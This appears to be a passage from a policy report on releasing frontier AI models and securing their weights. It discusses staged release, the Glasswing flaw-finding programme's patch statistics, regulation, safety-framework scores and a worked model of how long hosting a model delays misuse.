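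Stronger security is therefore worth most for a model with an ability that nobody else is close to publishing. It may also be worth the money when the lag before others publish the same ability is short, if a single early theft would be disastrous. An average share of benefit does not reflect that risk.

### Release in stages

A developer can choose levels of access between secrecy and publication. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. A developer might start with a few testers, then give defenders access, then sell hosted access with safeguards, and publish the weights only once there is good evidence that people can manage the risks.

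Anthropic went through some of these stages with its Mythos-class models. On 22 May 2026 it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers. The safeguards may have improved that quickly, but outsiders had no agreed test to check whether they had.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing them. Baptista and Chen reported that it also planned to limit the model's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own servers but not on other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, an approach that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as permanent.

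One developer's stages do not bind other developers. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Centre for Future Generations points out that an open-weight model, DeepSeek's updated R1, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had to establish that before DeepSeek published it. The think tank therefore wants common standards, with public AI safety institutes developing the tests. Until most leading developers follow such standards, the least cautious one effectively decides when open release happens.

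### What Glasswing's head start bought

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. Before they can, someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who then write the fix. Early access to a strong model mainly speeds up finding the flaw.

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Most partners have not said how many flaws they fixed, so Mozilla may be an unusually good case.

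The public figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are less encouraging. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings, which cover flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
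| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 75 (serious flaws only) | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | not available | 202 | 217 |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. They are the closest available to the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed about one candidate in 62 at that point.

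That ratio makes the programme look worse than it was, because a candidate is only something a model has flagged. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629 (12%) of them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so more of the delay came from waiting in the queue than from the repairs.

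Between the September and November counts, maintainers released 208 more fixes, or about 26 a week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported. The pace may improve, since many of the reports were recent.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but these customers also didn't have to persuade an outsider to fix them. For them, having staff who could change the code probably mattered more than having the most capable model.

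Garrity is harsher about the programme, finding that only 217 fixes had resulted from thousands of reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That number comes from the ledger, which Anthropic rarely updates and which has never matched the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counted 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports sent to them as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

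VulnCheck had also found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that fixes arrived in time, or that attackers had easier ways in.

A fix can help attackers before users install it, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. So even the count of 629 fixes overstates how many flaws attackers can no longer exploit.

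The head start also covered software unevenly. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that language models work best on material resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source software. The makers of specialised programs for factories or hospitals may therefore have gained less.

Glasswing therefore gave real protection to organisations that could repair their own software, but much less to programs that depend on volunteers. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the fixes installed. A developer planning another head start could arrange that help in advance.

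### When there is nothing to patch

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update the human body that way. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, defenders might need new vaccines, protective equipment and better ways of detecting an outbreak, some of which take years to prepare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such harms may be irreversible, which leaves little chance to learn from a first mistake.

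A delay without a defence mostly postpones the danger. Suppose an open-weight model of this kind creates a 2% chance of an attack each year. Over the next ten years, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18.3%.

If hosting delays the model's spread by six months, people are still exposed for nine and a half of those years, and the chance falls only to 17.5%. If governments also use the six months to build defences that halve the yearly risk, the chance falls to 9.1%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the defences.

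Delay still has some value, since people are safe for another six months and may find a defence nobody has thought of yet. But if a company expects others to publish a similar model before any defence is ready, it can't reasonably call a biological risk controlled just because its own model is on a server.

### What laws and companies already assume

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions theft and accidental leaks, but it does not define "adequate", and neither does the rest of the Act.

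The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code asks for extensive precautions against misuse and hacking. Companies that sign must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. The Code drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, evidently because its drafters saw little point in protecting such a model.

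California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague commitment.

Many of the promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

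Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The scores cover more than protection against theft, and they assess written commitments rather than actual security, so a company could guard its weights well and still score badly. But outsiders who have only the framework can't tell when such a company would consider its security too weak for its next model.

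### A decision for one model

A developer might train a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. The developer could publish the model's weights, or keep them on its servers and give access only to the software's makers and the plants' operators until they are ready for others to use it.

We assume that preparing the defence takes eight months: two to find and check the flaws, two to write and test the fixes, and four for the plants to install them during planned shutdowns. We also assume that an open-weight equivalent will appear in six months, and that thieves will steal the weights at a rate of 0.15 a year, the upper bound from the leading developers' clean record.

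The developer loses control when a thief takes the weights or the equivalent appears, whichever happens first. For a yearly theft rate r and a lag of L years, control lasts on average

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r = (1 − e^(−0.15 × 0.5)) / 0.15 ≈ 0.48 years,

or about 5.8 months. That is 2.2 months too short for the slowest plants. If the developer published the weights immediately, those plants would be exposed for all eight months, so hosting removes almost three quarters of their exposure even though it ends too early.

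The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Scenario | Months of control | Months to prepare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5.8 | 8 | 2.2 too short |
| Thefts fall to 0.025 a year | 6.0 | 8 | 2.0 too short |
| Thefts rise to 1.5 a year | 4.2 | 8 | 3.8 too short |
| Open-weight equivalent after 4 months | 3.9 | 8 | 4.1 too short |
| Open-weight equivalent after 10 months | 9.4 | 8 | 1.4 to spare |
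| Plants are ready in 4 months | 5.8 | 4 | 1.8 to spare |
| Defence takes five years | 5.8 | 60 | 54.2 too short |

These are averages. Even when the plants need only four months, there is a 5% chance that a thief gets the weights before they finish. The calculation also leaves out approved users who misuse the model and outsiders who use their logins.

On these numbers, the developer should host the model, restrict access and start work with the plants before announcing the model, since each month of early work removes a month of exposure. It should not tell the plants that hosting will keep them safe for as long as the work takes. Some plants could disconnect their control systems from the internet in the meantime, which would protect them against many attacks.

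The time needed to prepare a defence matters most. It varies far more than the other inputs, from weeks for a company repairing its own code to many years for some biological threats, and the developer can often shorten it by paying for reviewers and engineers. The open-weight lag is the second most important input, but one company can do little to lengthen it. The theft rate makes a large difference only if so many thefts stay secret that the true rate is many times higher than the public record suggests.
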